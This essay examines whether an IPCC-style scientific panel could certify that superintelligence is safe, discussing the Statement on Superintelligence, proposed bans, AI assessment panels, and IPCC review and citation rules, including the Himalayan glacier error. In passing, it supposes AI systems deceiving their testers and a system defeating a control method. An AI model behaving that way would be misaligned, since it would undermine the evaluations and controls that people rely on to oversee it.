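# Could an IPCC-style assessment certify that superintelligence is safe?

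## The call for a scientific consensus on superintelligence and the IPCC as a model

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build one in the coming decade. A large group of scientists and public figures wants governments to forbid this until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. People usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for how scientists could reach and declare such an agreement. The IPCC is a body of 195 member governments that has scientists assess published climate research, and nearly every government accepts its findings.

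The best-known demand of this kind is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" the work has strong public support and there is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, soon reported more than 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first signatories. In a US poll the institute published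 with the Statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### What the condition leaves open

Signatories interpret the sentence differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording supports both readings. Which is more accurate depends on whether anyone could ever meet the condition, and that depends on several things the Statement leaves out.

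In the claim on which scientists would have to agree, "it" stands for the development of superintelligence, so the claim is a prediction, partly about what people will do. Researchers might all accept that some method of building a superintelligence is safe and still doubt that every company would use it once the ban was lifted. Bengio's comment in the same announcement sets a different and very demanding standard, which applies to the design of the system. He wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through malicious use or through misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

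Certifying that superintelligence is safe would also require agreement on how much risk people ought to accept. Experts could all agree that a project carried a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody and still disagree about whether to call it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far out of line with practice elsewhere. They point to the nuclear industry, which takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison rules out 10% but doesn't establish what level of risk would be acceptable.

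"Broad" is no easier to define. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is not a consensus on safety. If the figure fell to 5%, it would still be unclear whether to dismiss the remaining dissenters as a fringe or treat their views as a warning. It is also unclear whose opinion should count, since many of the people who know most about these systems work for the companies that want to build them.

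Finally, "not lifted before" makes consensus necessary but not sufficient for ending the prohibition. Somebody would still have to lift it, and the Statement doesn't specify who. That omission is fair in a single sentence whose stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, but anyone who wants to turn the sentence into law has to specify who can lift the prohibition.

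### Two attempts to write the prohibition down

Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. It relies mainly on limits on computing power. Countries that join would forbid any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. Because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, member countries would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and other powerful states might join the council later.

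The draft is tentative about how the restrictions would end. The conditions "may include" a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems; an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work; strong controls on misuse and proliferation; and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This consensus is narrower than the Statement's and easier to make sense of, because scientists would agree only on whether certain methods work. Other conditions cover who uses those methods and how carefully. But the outline of these conditions names no body to establish that the consensus exists, and governments hold the power to change the agreement. Scher and colleagues also foresee the restrictions ending in a less orderly way, without any scientific finding,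 as leaders weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does. It includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary has no condition for ending the ban on such systems. Three weeks before introducing the bill, the sponsors promised to "permanently ban" them in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. If the bill passed and scientists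 later agreed that superintelligence was safe, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could build it.

The bill does set an administrative condition for lifting one restriction, but that restriction covers systems other than superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The department would write the rules and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), give final approval before a company releases an advanced system to the public. An advisory board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice but would have no say over whether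 the ban on superintelligence continues.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, rejects a permanent and unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. His position is closer to the Statement than the bill is, but it again raises the problem of who judges when those ideas are good enough.

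### The IPCC

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988 to review the state of knowledge about climate change, its social and economic effects and the possible responses, with a future international treaty in mind. Its authors assess published research and judge what conclusions it supports, but they do no new research for the panel. They work in three Working Groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (reducing emissions). A full set of reports takes six to seven years, and the panel has completed six sets.

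The IPCC is unusual in how it divides work between governments and scientists. Governments help choose the questions, nominate many of the experts, and comment on drafts. The experts assess the evidence and write the reports, which inform policy but do not prescribe it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the experts try to reach agreement by argument rather than voting and, where they cannot, report the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. Governments review the wording of each report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

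Governments agree to the text of an IPCC summary before it is published. They are not supposed to reopen it when they negotiate a climate treaty, so it is close to binding in those talks, though it has no legal force. This appeals to people who worry about AI. The United States and China may distrust each other's laboratories, but if both had approved the same description of the danger, they could at least start arguing about what to do.

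### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

The idea gained prominence in October 2023, shortly before the British government's first summit on AI safety. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Eight days later, they and five others, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published its design principles. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) is modelled on the IPCC's regular reports, worldwide membership and distance from policymaking. At first, the panel would only gather facts about which models exist, what they can do, what the risks are and where the technology is heading.

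Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal leaves out the role that governments play in negotiating the IPCC's text. They wanted computer scientists and researchers to run the panel instead of "political appointees or diplomats", and their design principles include as little entanglement with politics as possible. This protects the science but gives up a source of influence, since the IPCC's summaries carry weight with governments partly because governments negotiated them. The proposal also goes beyond the IPCC by having the panel help develop measures where none have been agreed. Climate scientists, by contrast, had thermometer records long before the IPCC existed.

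Governments did commission a report at that summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed it, and it became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led the work, which involved 96 experts. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. The 2025 edition came out at that year's summit in Paris, the third after those in Britain and Seoul. The report's main purpose is to gather and explain the evidence, including any points on which experts already agree.

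By 2024 several bodies were producing or considering scientific assessments of AI's risks, and the question had become how their work would fit together. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues draw the lesson from climate change that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. They don't assume that a single panel will provide that picture, as the IPCC did for the climate, since the British-led report, the United Nations, the OECD and the national AI safety institutes all had some claim to the role. They also warn that AI is harder to assess than climate change because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict, and more closely tied to national strategic interests.

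In April 2025, while diplomats were negotiating over a UN panel, three political scientists proposed that governments approve its reports, as they do at the IPCC, but without needing unanimity. Under *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), independent experts would draft a report every year and a council of 40 member states would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. A two-thirds vote could also change the experts' wording, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. These rules are meant to save time, since a yearly report leaves no room for IPCC-style bargaining. The voting threshold matters for the Statement because 27 states could approve a report over the objections of 13, and those 13 might include the countries where the leading AI companies are. The proposal calls for those countries to sit on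 the council but does not give them a veto.

Bommasani, by contrast, would leave the matter to scientists. Bommasani's paper distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. AI has plenty of evidence and, in the International AI Safety Report, a good example of synthesis, but Bommasani finds no real mechanism for forming a consensus. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024, should supply one. The suggestions are modest: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of the participants before and after. Bommasani would adopt the IPCC's open participation, reasoned agreement and honest language about uncertainty, but not its practice of having governments approve the summaries.

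An obvious objection to an IPCC-style assessment is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect machines to displace all human labour within a few years, while others think AI is an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people who differ on the large questions can still agree on smaller ones, such as which tests of an AI model are trustworthy or how to set thresholds for applying rules. This seems right, but agreement on those smaller questions would not answer the question in the Statement. Bommasani also admits that seeking consensus can marginalize extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

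The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts first met in March 2026. Like the IPCC, it synthesizes existing research for governments, but it shares little of the IPCC's structure. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel reports every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, with less scrutiny. Developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel, but richer countries blocked any such link. A plenary of all member states settles the IPCC's rules, while the resolution that created the AI panel didn't specify how its rules would be settled. Four of the forty experts hold their main jobs at large US technology companies,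 which Oweke thinks makes independence from the industry doubtful.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It adds that policymakers need good evidence to regulate well but may get it too late to act. The next report is due for a second meeting in May 2027.

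### Summary, verdict and decision

All of these proposals are meant to build a shared understanding of AI and its risks. Morse and colleagues come closest to a safety standard by proposing a working group that might suggest thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk. None of the proposals would have a panel certify that a system is safe, which is a larger and different task.

Medicine keeps evidence summaries, verdicts and decisions fairly separate. Researchers summarise what the trials of a new drug show, including where the results conflict. A committee of outside experts may then vote on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This vote is a verdict, which requires a standard to judge the drug against. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, then decides whether to approve the drug, and the committee's vote does not bind it. The regulator's decision has legal force,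 and somebody is answerable for it.

The IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel mostly provide summaries. The Statement's condition calls for a verdict and a decision made only after it. Under the MIRI draft, governments decide, and they might wait for a verdict on alignment methods, among other things. Sanders and Casar would make the decision in advance, by statute, with an expert board that only advises.

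A good summary can contain something like a verdict when the news is bad. The UN panel could warn that safeguards are falling behind because people can observe safeguards failing, and a handful of well-documented failures can support the warning. A finding that superintelligence is safe has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet, in a system that nobody has built. More reports of the same kind, however careful, will not necessarily establish that.

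Suleyman and Schmidt thought the IPCC a promising model because it does not conduct research or propose policy, and so avoids the conflicts of interest that a more active role brings. A panel whose finding could end a ban on superintelligence would not have that protection. Companies with fortunes at stake and governments that feared falling behind would have a reason to fight over its membership and the wording of its reports.

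## How the 2021 climate science report was written and reviewed

The IPCC has detailed rules about who writes its reports and how the authors must deal with criticism. Working Group I's report on the physical science of climate change, finished in August 2021 as part of the sixth assessment, is a good example of how these rules work. It is about 2,500 pages long and is best known for finding that human influence has unequivocally warmed the climate. The IPCC published the drafts along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers, so outsiders can see how the text changed.

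### The outline and the authors

According to the IPCC timeline, work began in May 2017 at a meeting in Addis Ababa, where experts drafted an outline. Governments approved it that September, before the IPCC had chosen any authors, and the authors could not alter it afterwards. The IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for chapter 2 includes a reviewer's complaint that the chapter is about observations but its title doesn't mention them. The authors replied that they could not change a title that governments had agreed. Another reviewer thought the chapter covered too much and neglected the atmosphere, and the authors answered that changing this was "not in the gift of the authors".

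The IPCC then gave governments, observer organisations (outside bodies that may attend its meetings) and members of its elected leadership six weeks to nominate authors. The Bureau of each Working Group, a small elected committee that runs the group's work, made the selection. For the sixth assessment as a whole, the Bureaus picked 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC factsheet (2021). They could also choose experts whom nobody had nominated but whose publications they knew.

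Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a team of authors should reflect the range of views and expertise in its field. It should normally include at least two people from developing countries, mix newcomers with people who have worked on earlier IPCC reports, and balance men and women. The IPCC counts 234 authors from 64 countries on the 2021 report. Of these, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, 63% were new to the IPCC and 28% were women. These figures don't measure the range of views, which is much harder to count.

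The report's 234 authors included 167 lead authors, who wrote the sections of each chapter by synthesising published research. Another 31 were coordinating lead authors, who did the same work and also took responsibility for a whole chapter. If some lead authors hold a scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, the team has to record it. Lead authors can also enlist contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data on a particular point but have no control over the chapter's final text.

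The remaining 36 were review editors, who check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that real controversies appear in the text. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not write or review that chapter. They report to governments in writing, but the lead authors make the final decisions on the chapter's text before it goes to governments. None of these people receive a salary from the IPCC, although the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, tells applicants to expect about three years of work that is sometimes full-time.

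### Rounds of review

Experts normally review the first draft for eight weeks, and for less than six only if governments allow it. Experts and governments then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Finally, governments comment in writing on the Summary for Policymakers before they meet to approve it line by line. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) gives the number of comments in each round.

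| Draft | Reviewers | Dates | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Experts | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 23,462 |
| Second | Experts and governments | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 51,387 |
| Final | Governments | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | 3,158 |

The second round of review was due to end in April 2020, but the IPCC extended it by almost six weeks because of the pandemic. The finished report cites over 14,000 works, which had to be accepted for publication by 31 January 2021.

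According to an IPCC infographic, 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments (about a quarter of the IPCC's member governments) reviewed the report. Experts declare their own expertise when they register, and the IPCC turns few of them away. The IPCC (2020) therefore warns that reviewing a report is not a qualification and does not give anyone credibility elsewhere.

Authors have to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the answers when the report comes out (IPCC, 2021). For the 2021 report this meant 74,849 answers, or almost 380 for each coordinating and lead author.

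### One comment and its answer

Chapter 4 of the report covers projections of the future climate. In the second draft, a box on global temperature over the next few years drew partly on "initialized" predictions from three climate models. To make such a prediction, modellers start a model from the observed state of the oceans and atmosphere and run it forward about ten years, much as weather forecasters do over a few days.

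Wolfgang Müller, a reviewer from Germany, pointed out in comment 7451 that forecasts for 2019 to 2028 were available from at least three more, and offered help from the international project that coordinates this work (DCPP). The IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the chapter records the authors' reply: "Accepted. Eight DCPP models are used." In a related comment, Müller asked the authors to use these forecasts in the main section on the near term as well, with maps of how well they had performed. The authors replied that they had assessed much more of the literature on such forecasts, but did not mention the maps.

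Müller's comment led the box to draw on eight models instead of three, which gives a better idea of how much forecasts differ. It did not overturn a conclusion, and few of the comments near it in the record could have. One reviewer of chapter 2 persuaded the authors to drop the term "Medieval Warm Period" by arguing that it suggests the whole world was warm at once. Another got them to state uncertainty ranges consistently. Many comments only correct spelling or capital letters.

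Authors also refuse requests, sometimes with long explanations. Christophe Cassou, a reviewer from France, wanted chapter 4 to use every available simulation. The authors declined because some modelling groups had run their models many more times than others and would have had too much influence on the result. François Gervais, also from France, listed six reasons to distrust the models and asked the authors to tone down the chapter's "alarmism". They replied that Gervais had cherry-picked evidence and ignored "the much, much larger body of evidence" behind their assessment.

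This kind of review works well when a critic can point to research that the authors missed or misread. It also depends on the authors being able to reply, as they did to Gervais, that most of the evidence contradicts the critic's claim.

### Choosing authors for a superintelligence assessment

If governments used the same procedure to assess whether anyone could build a superintelligence safely, they would first have to agree on an outline. If the outline left out the question of whether AI systems might deceive the people testing them, reviewers could complain, but the authors could not add a chapter. Governments eager to end a prohibition would therefore have a reason to keep the outline narrow.

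They would then have to nominate authors. The nearest precedent is the UN's scientific panel on AI, for which three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly approved the forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Desmarais, 2026, for Euronews). Ukraine abstained. It supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

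The IPCC's rules let a Bureau choose people whom no government has nominated, so American researchers could serve even if the US government refused to nominate them. But the US government would then find it easier to reject the panel's conclusions. That would matter because many of the companies that a prohibition would restrain are based in the United States.

### Conflicts of interest

The IPCC's (2016) conflict-of-interest policy, which applied to the 2021 report, distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. Under the policy, people with strong opinions are biased, and the remedy is to put people with other opinions on the same team. A conflict of interest exists when someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. The IPCC (2024) kept these definitions when it last amended the policy.

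The United Nations' *Panel Members* now lists Yoshua Bengio as co-chair of the UN panel. His signature on the Statement would count at most as bias, which colleagues with other views could balance. An engineer with shares in a company that hopes to build superintelligence would have a conflict of interest, because a finding of safety would let the company go ahead and could make the shares far more valuable. The engineer could sell the shares but would still depend on the company for a salary.

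The policy would nevertheless let in many people with ties to the industry. It covers only current interests, so a former employee who has sold all their shares could serve, and so could a professor who hopes to work for an AI company. It applies to the IPCC's leadership, technical staff, lead authors and review editors, but not to contributing authors or expert reviewers. It also allows an exception for an author with a "unique contribution" to make, if a committee thinks the conflict can be managed and publicly explains why.

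Funding is less clear-cut. The IPCC asks authors to disclose grants, consultancies and free equipment or facilities from any company with an interest in the subject. An academic who had free computing time from an AI developer would have to declare it, and the Bureau would have to decide whether it mattered. Such decisions would largely determine how many qualified people the policy excluded. Company employees make up four of the forty members of the UN panel, which also covers ethics and the social effects of AI. Their share is presumably much higher among people who have trained and tested the most advanced systems.

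The IPCC has been lenient about where its authors and review editors work. In the Global Policy Forum's *Civil Society Letter to the IPCC Chair* (2017), campaign groups protested that employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco were authors on a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The US government had nominated the ExxonMobil employee. Truthout's *IPCC Reports Analysis of Fossil Fuel Industry Excluded From Policymakers Brief* describes similar appointments to the sixth assessment's report on mitigation, where a senior Aramco employee was a coordinating lead author and a longtime Chevron employee was a review editor. Julia Steinberger, a lead author of the same report, considered this an untenable conflict of interest that disclosure forms did not resolve. The practice continues in the next assessment, where Mustafa Babiker, who has worked for Aramco for almost two decades, will be a coordinating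 lead author (Mathiesen 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*).

The case for including company staff is stronger for AI companies than for oil companies. Climate scientists can measure the temperature of the atmosphere without an oil company's help, but AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, including unpublished results from failed experiments and safety tests. A panel without anyone from these companies might endorse a safety method that insiders already know to be fragile.

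But including company staff would also do more damage. An IPCC report doesn't authorize anything, so an oil company's employee can at most influence how it describes the options. If a finding of safety could end a ban, company staff who helped write it would be helping to license their own employers. The IPCC's policy also aims to avoid situations where a reasonable person might dismiss its work simply because a conflict of interest exists. People would have good reason to doubt a reassurance signed by company staff, though little reason to dismiss a warning that staff had signed against their own interests.

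A sensible compromise would be to let company staff serve as contributing authors and reviewers, while people without a stake in the result write the chapters. The IPCC's rules already allow this. Some knowledge would still be missing, because employees who have promised to keep their company's secrets could not reveal them in any role, including lead author. Solving that problem would require obliging the companies to open their records to the panel, which the IPCC has no power to do.

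The panel would also need to be more open about its members' interests than the IPCC is. The IPCC keeps disclosure forms confidential and destroys them five years after an assessment cycle ends. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. Open review might also need tighter rules, because a company or campaign group could use AI to write a hundred thousand plausible comments, and under the IPCC's rules the authors would have to answer all of them.

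### A range of views

Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, so the choice of authors could largely determine the finding. One option is to make each team resemble the field. The 2021 report had an average of about fifteen coordinating and lead authors per chapter. Based on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about six people on a representative team of that size would see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The team would probably disagree in the same way as the survey respondents.

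Another option is to select for expertise, as the IPCC does, but this could bias the result in either direction. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to spend years publishing on it, so a Bureau that looked for publications on the safety of superintelligence would mostly find people who were worried. If it looked for experience in building the most advanced systems, it would find many people who had already decided such systems were worth building.

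Climate science has the same problem in a milder form. The evidence has narrowed the range of views a competent scientist can defend, so a Bureau doesn't need to give half the seats to people who doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Gervais could still take part as a reviewer, and the authors could answer by citing the rest of the literature. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so authors who received a similar list of objections, from either side, would have much less evidence to cite.

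Authors assessing the safety of superintelligence would often disagree, and would then have to record any valid dissent. A chapter might report that most of its authors expect a certain safety method to keep working as AI systems become more capable, while three expect it to fail. That chapter would meet the IPCC's standards. But someone would still have to decide whether three dissenters were enough to keep the prohibition in place, and the IPCC's rules for authors and reviewers contain no test for that.

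## The Himalayan glacier error and the rules on evidence

Expert review works only if authors act on reviewers' comments and check the sources they cite. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, one team did neither, and the panel reported that Himalayan glaciers would very probably vanish by 2035 if warming continued, which was physically impossible. The mistake prompted an outside review of the IPCC and a revision of its rules on what authors may cite. Much of the evidence about AI safety fits those rules badly.

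### Where the date came from

The claim appeared in 2007 in the chapter on Asia in Working Group II's report on the impacts of climate change. The chapter's authors wrote that, at the current rate, the chance of the Himalayan glaciers vanishing by 2035 or even earlier was "very high". The next sentence said they would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The source for the paragraph was a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental campaign group.

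WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in New Scientist, a popular magazine. According to Science News' *IPCC relied on unvetted Himalaya melt figure*, the reporter, Fred Pearce, had seen comments in an Indian publication attributed to Syed Hasnain, a glaciologist in Delhi, and contacted him. In Pearce's account, which News World of Science reposted as *Debate heats up over IPCC melting glaciers claim* (2010), Hasnain replied by email that all the glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. Hasnain never repeated this in a peer-reviewed journal and later called it "speculative". But he told the Christian Science Monitor that he had not given such a date, and that he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier but hadn't asked for a correction because New Scientist was not a scientific journal. Whichever account is right, WWF repeated the date without verifying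 it, and Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC did the same.

Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced the area figures to a different source, a 1996 paper by V.M. Kotlyakov, who expected all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Somebody apparently scrambled the digits of the year and applied the worldwide total to the Himalayas. Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, told Lincoln Daily News (2010) that the Himalayas have only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers. The area the IPCC predicted would remain was therefore about three times the area that existed. Cogley also found that a table gave the retreat of one glacier, 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1965, as 135.2 metres a year. The correct rate is about 24 metres a year, and somebody seems to have divided by 21 years instead of 120.

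Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999 to vanish by 2035. By then many people, including the IPCC's chairman, had repeated the 2035 claim in good faith.

### The comments on the draft

The IPCC keeps every review comment and reply, so outsiders could later work out who had noticed what. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, went through the record in its review *Climate change assessments* (2010). Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, two of twelve expert comments concerned the glacier claim.

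David Saltz, of Ben Gurion University, spotted the contradiction between the two sentences: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted the claim for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, where measurements suggested the ice was expanding. Fowler supplied references, but the authors replied that they could not get hold of them and would consider them for the final version. The Council found that if the authors had looked, they would have read two peer-reviewed articles that were at the very least more cautious.

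A member of the IPCC's technical staff complained that the section had only one reference, and the authors answered that they had added more. The Indian government, commenting on the draft Summary for Policymakers, called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and said it should be supported with a reference or removed. The authors cut and reworded that part of the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter and in the longer Technical Summary.

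None of these reviewers said outright that the date was wrong, although Hood (2010) reported that another expert claimed to have warned of the mistake. Plenty of people within the IPCC could have said so. RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, observes that Working Group I's report for the same assessment had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. Georg Kaser, who helped write it, was the first to discover the error. The right projections were in the first volume of the assessment, but the Asia chapter, in the second, relied on a campaign group instead.

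### The correction and the outside review

The IPCC's leaders issued a correction on 20 January 2010, acknowledging that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied (IPCC, 2010). They expressed regret but stood by the broader conclusion that glaciers would melt faster during the century and leave less water for people downstream. RealClimate estimated that repairing the report meant deleting two sentences on page 493.

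The damage to the science was small because little depended on those sentences. Many independent measurements support the conclusion that glaciers are shrinking. A finding that superintelligence is safe, however, might depend on a few tests of one safety method, perhaps all run by the company that invented it. If somebody had misreported one of those tests, the finding could lose its support.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. Scientific American counted this as at least the sixth review of the IPCC in a year. The Council blamed the glacier error on authors who neglected thoughtful comments and did not evaluate their source properly, and on review editors who let this happen. The rules already required authors to assess the quality of any source that had not been peer-reviewed. They also required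 a label on each such source in the reference list, but the Council found few labels in the 2007 reports.

The Council did not want to ban this "grey literature", meaning reports and data published outside journals. It cited an analysis of the references in the IPCC's previous assessment, which found that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and only 36% in Working Group III, which covers ways of reducing emissions. Anyone writing about energy needs company reports and International Energy Agency figures. The Council instead asked for clearer guidance, a list of unacceptable sources, and labels that authors actually used. It also wanted review editors to pick out the most significant comments so that authors could answer those in detail and ignore spelling corrections.

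The IPCC adopted some of these recommendations. It wrote new guidance for review editors and raised their maximum number to four per chapter, partly because of the workload (IPCC 2011). It also named certain kinds of source as unacceptable. But in the 2021 report, authors still answered comments about capital letters, and the present rules don't require labels on sources that lack peer review, which go into the reference list with all the others. The IPCC also didn't solve a deeper problem that the Council had raised, that the people in charge of a report choose its review editors.

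### What IPCC authors may cite

The rules on sources are in an annex to the IPCC's procedures. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work where it is available. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and other organisations, but they take on extra responsibility for checking these sources. Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social networks, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results are unacceptable.

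Authors may cite a source that the public can neither read nor buy if they send a copy to the IPCC's technical staff and reviewers can see it on request. The secretariat must keep the copy after publication in case someone later alleges an error. The annex sets no cut-off date for new papers, so each report has its own. For the 2021 report, it fell just over six months before publication. On the same timetable, an AI report due in August 2027 would have to leave out anything researchers finished after January.

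These rules would have kept out Pearce's article and Hasnain's email, but an author today could still cite the WWF report as the work of an "other organisation" after checking it. So the rules offer little protection unless somebody does the checking.

The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors in 2011. A person who suspects an error reports it to the secretariat, and the current leaders of the Working Group decide whether to pursue it and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the error, other experts examine the text, if necessary in a committee of at least three people who had no part in that assessment. If everyone agrees there is an error but not on how to correct it, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" and leaves the matter to a later assessment.

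This procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody may use it to introduce later research. That is reasonable for climate reports, which would otherwise need constant rewriting, but it would be dangerous in a safety certificate. Suppose a panel found that a method for controlling superintelligence worked, and a month later researchers discovered how a system could defeat it. Under the IPCC's procedure, this would be new knowledge, not an error, so the finding would stand until the next assessment. Anyone who lifted a ban based on that finding would need a separate, much faster way to withdraw it.

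### The evidence on AI safety

AI researchers publish much of their work outside journals, at conferences or as preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Companies describe their own safety tests in "system cards" that accompany new models, and outside evaluators publish reports on their own websites. The table shows how an assessment that copied the IPCC's rules would probably treat each kind of source.

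| Source | Admissible? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Yes | Referees rarely rerun the experiments |
| Preprints | Yes, if the authors check them | Possibly no independent review at all |
| Company system cards | Yes, as industry reports | The company chooses what to disclose |
| Evaluators' reports | Yes, as reports by research organisations | They may rest on confidential data |
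| Forum and blog posts | No | Some researchers publish ideas nowhere else |
| Conversations with company staff | No | Reviewers cannot check them |
| Confidential company data | Only if reviewers can see a copy | Competitors could be among the reviewers |

Some of these answers are debatable. The IPCC's annex doesn't mention preprints, but its procedures allow unpublished manuscripts if reviewers can read them and IPCC authors can fully justify using them. A preprint submitted to a journal could therefore clearly be cited. A preprint never submitted to a journal would have to count as a research institution's report. The annex lists conference papers among the sources that need extra checking, although the leading machine-learning conferences referee their papers and an AI panel would surely give those papers priority.

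The ban on blogs would be harder to apply. It would keep out a lot of careless speculation, but also RealClimate's account of the glacier error, which was correct and written by specialists. Researchers who worry about superintelligence have worked out many of their arguments on forums. A panel could ask them to rewrite the best arguments as papers, but this would take months and wouldn't by itself improve them.

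An AI panel would therefore resemble Working Group III more than Working Group I, because much of its evidence would be grey literature that needs a lot of checking. This checking is manageable for most published sources. Authors can read a preprint critically, ask for its data and look for attempts to repeat the result, but they cannot do any of this with evidence that a company keeps private.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

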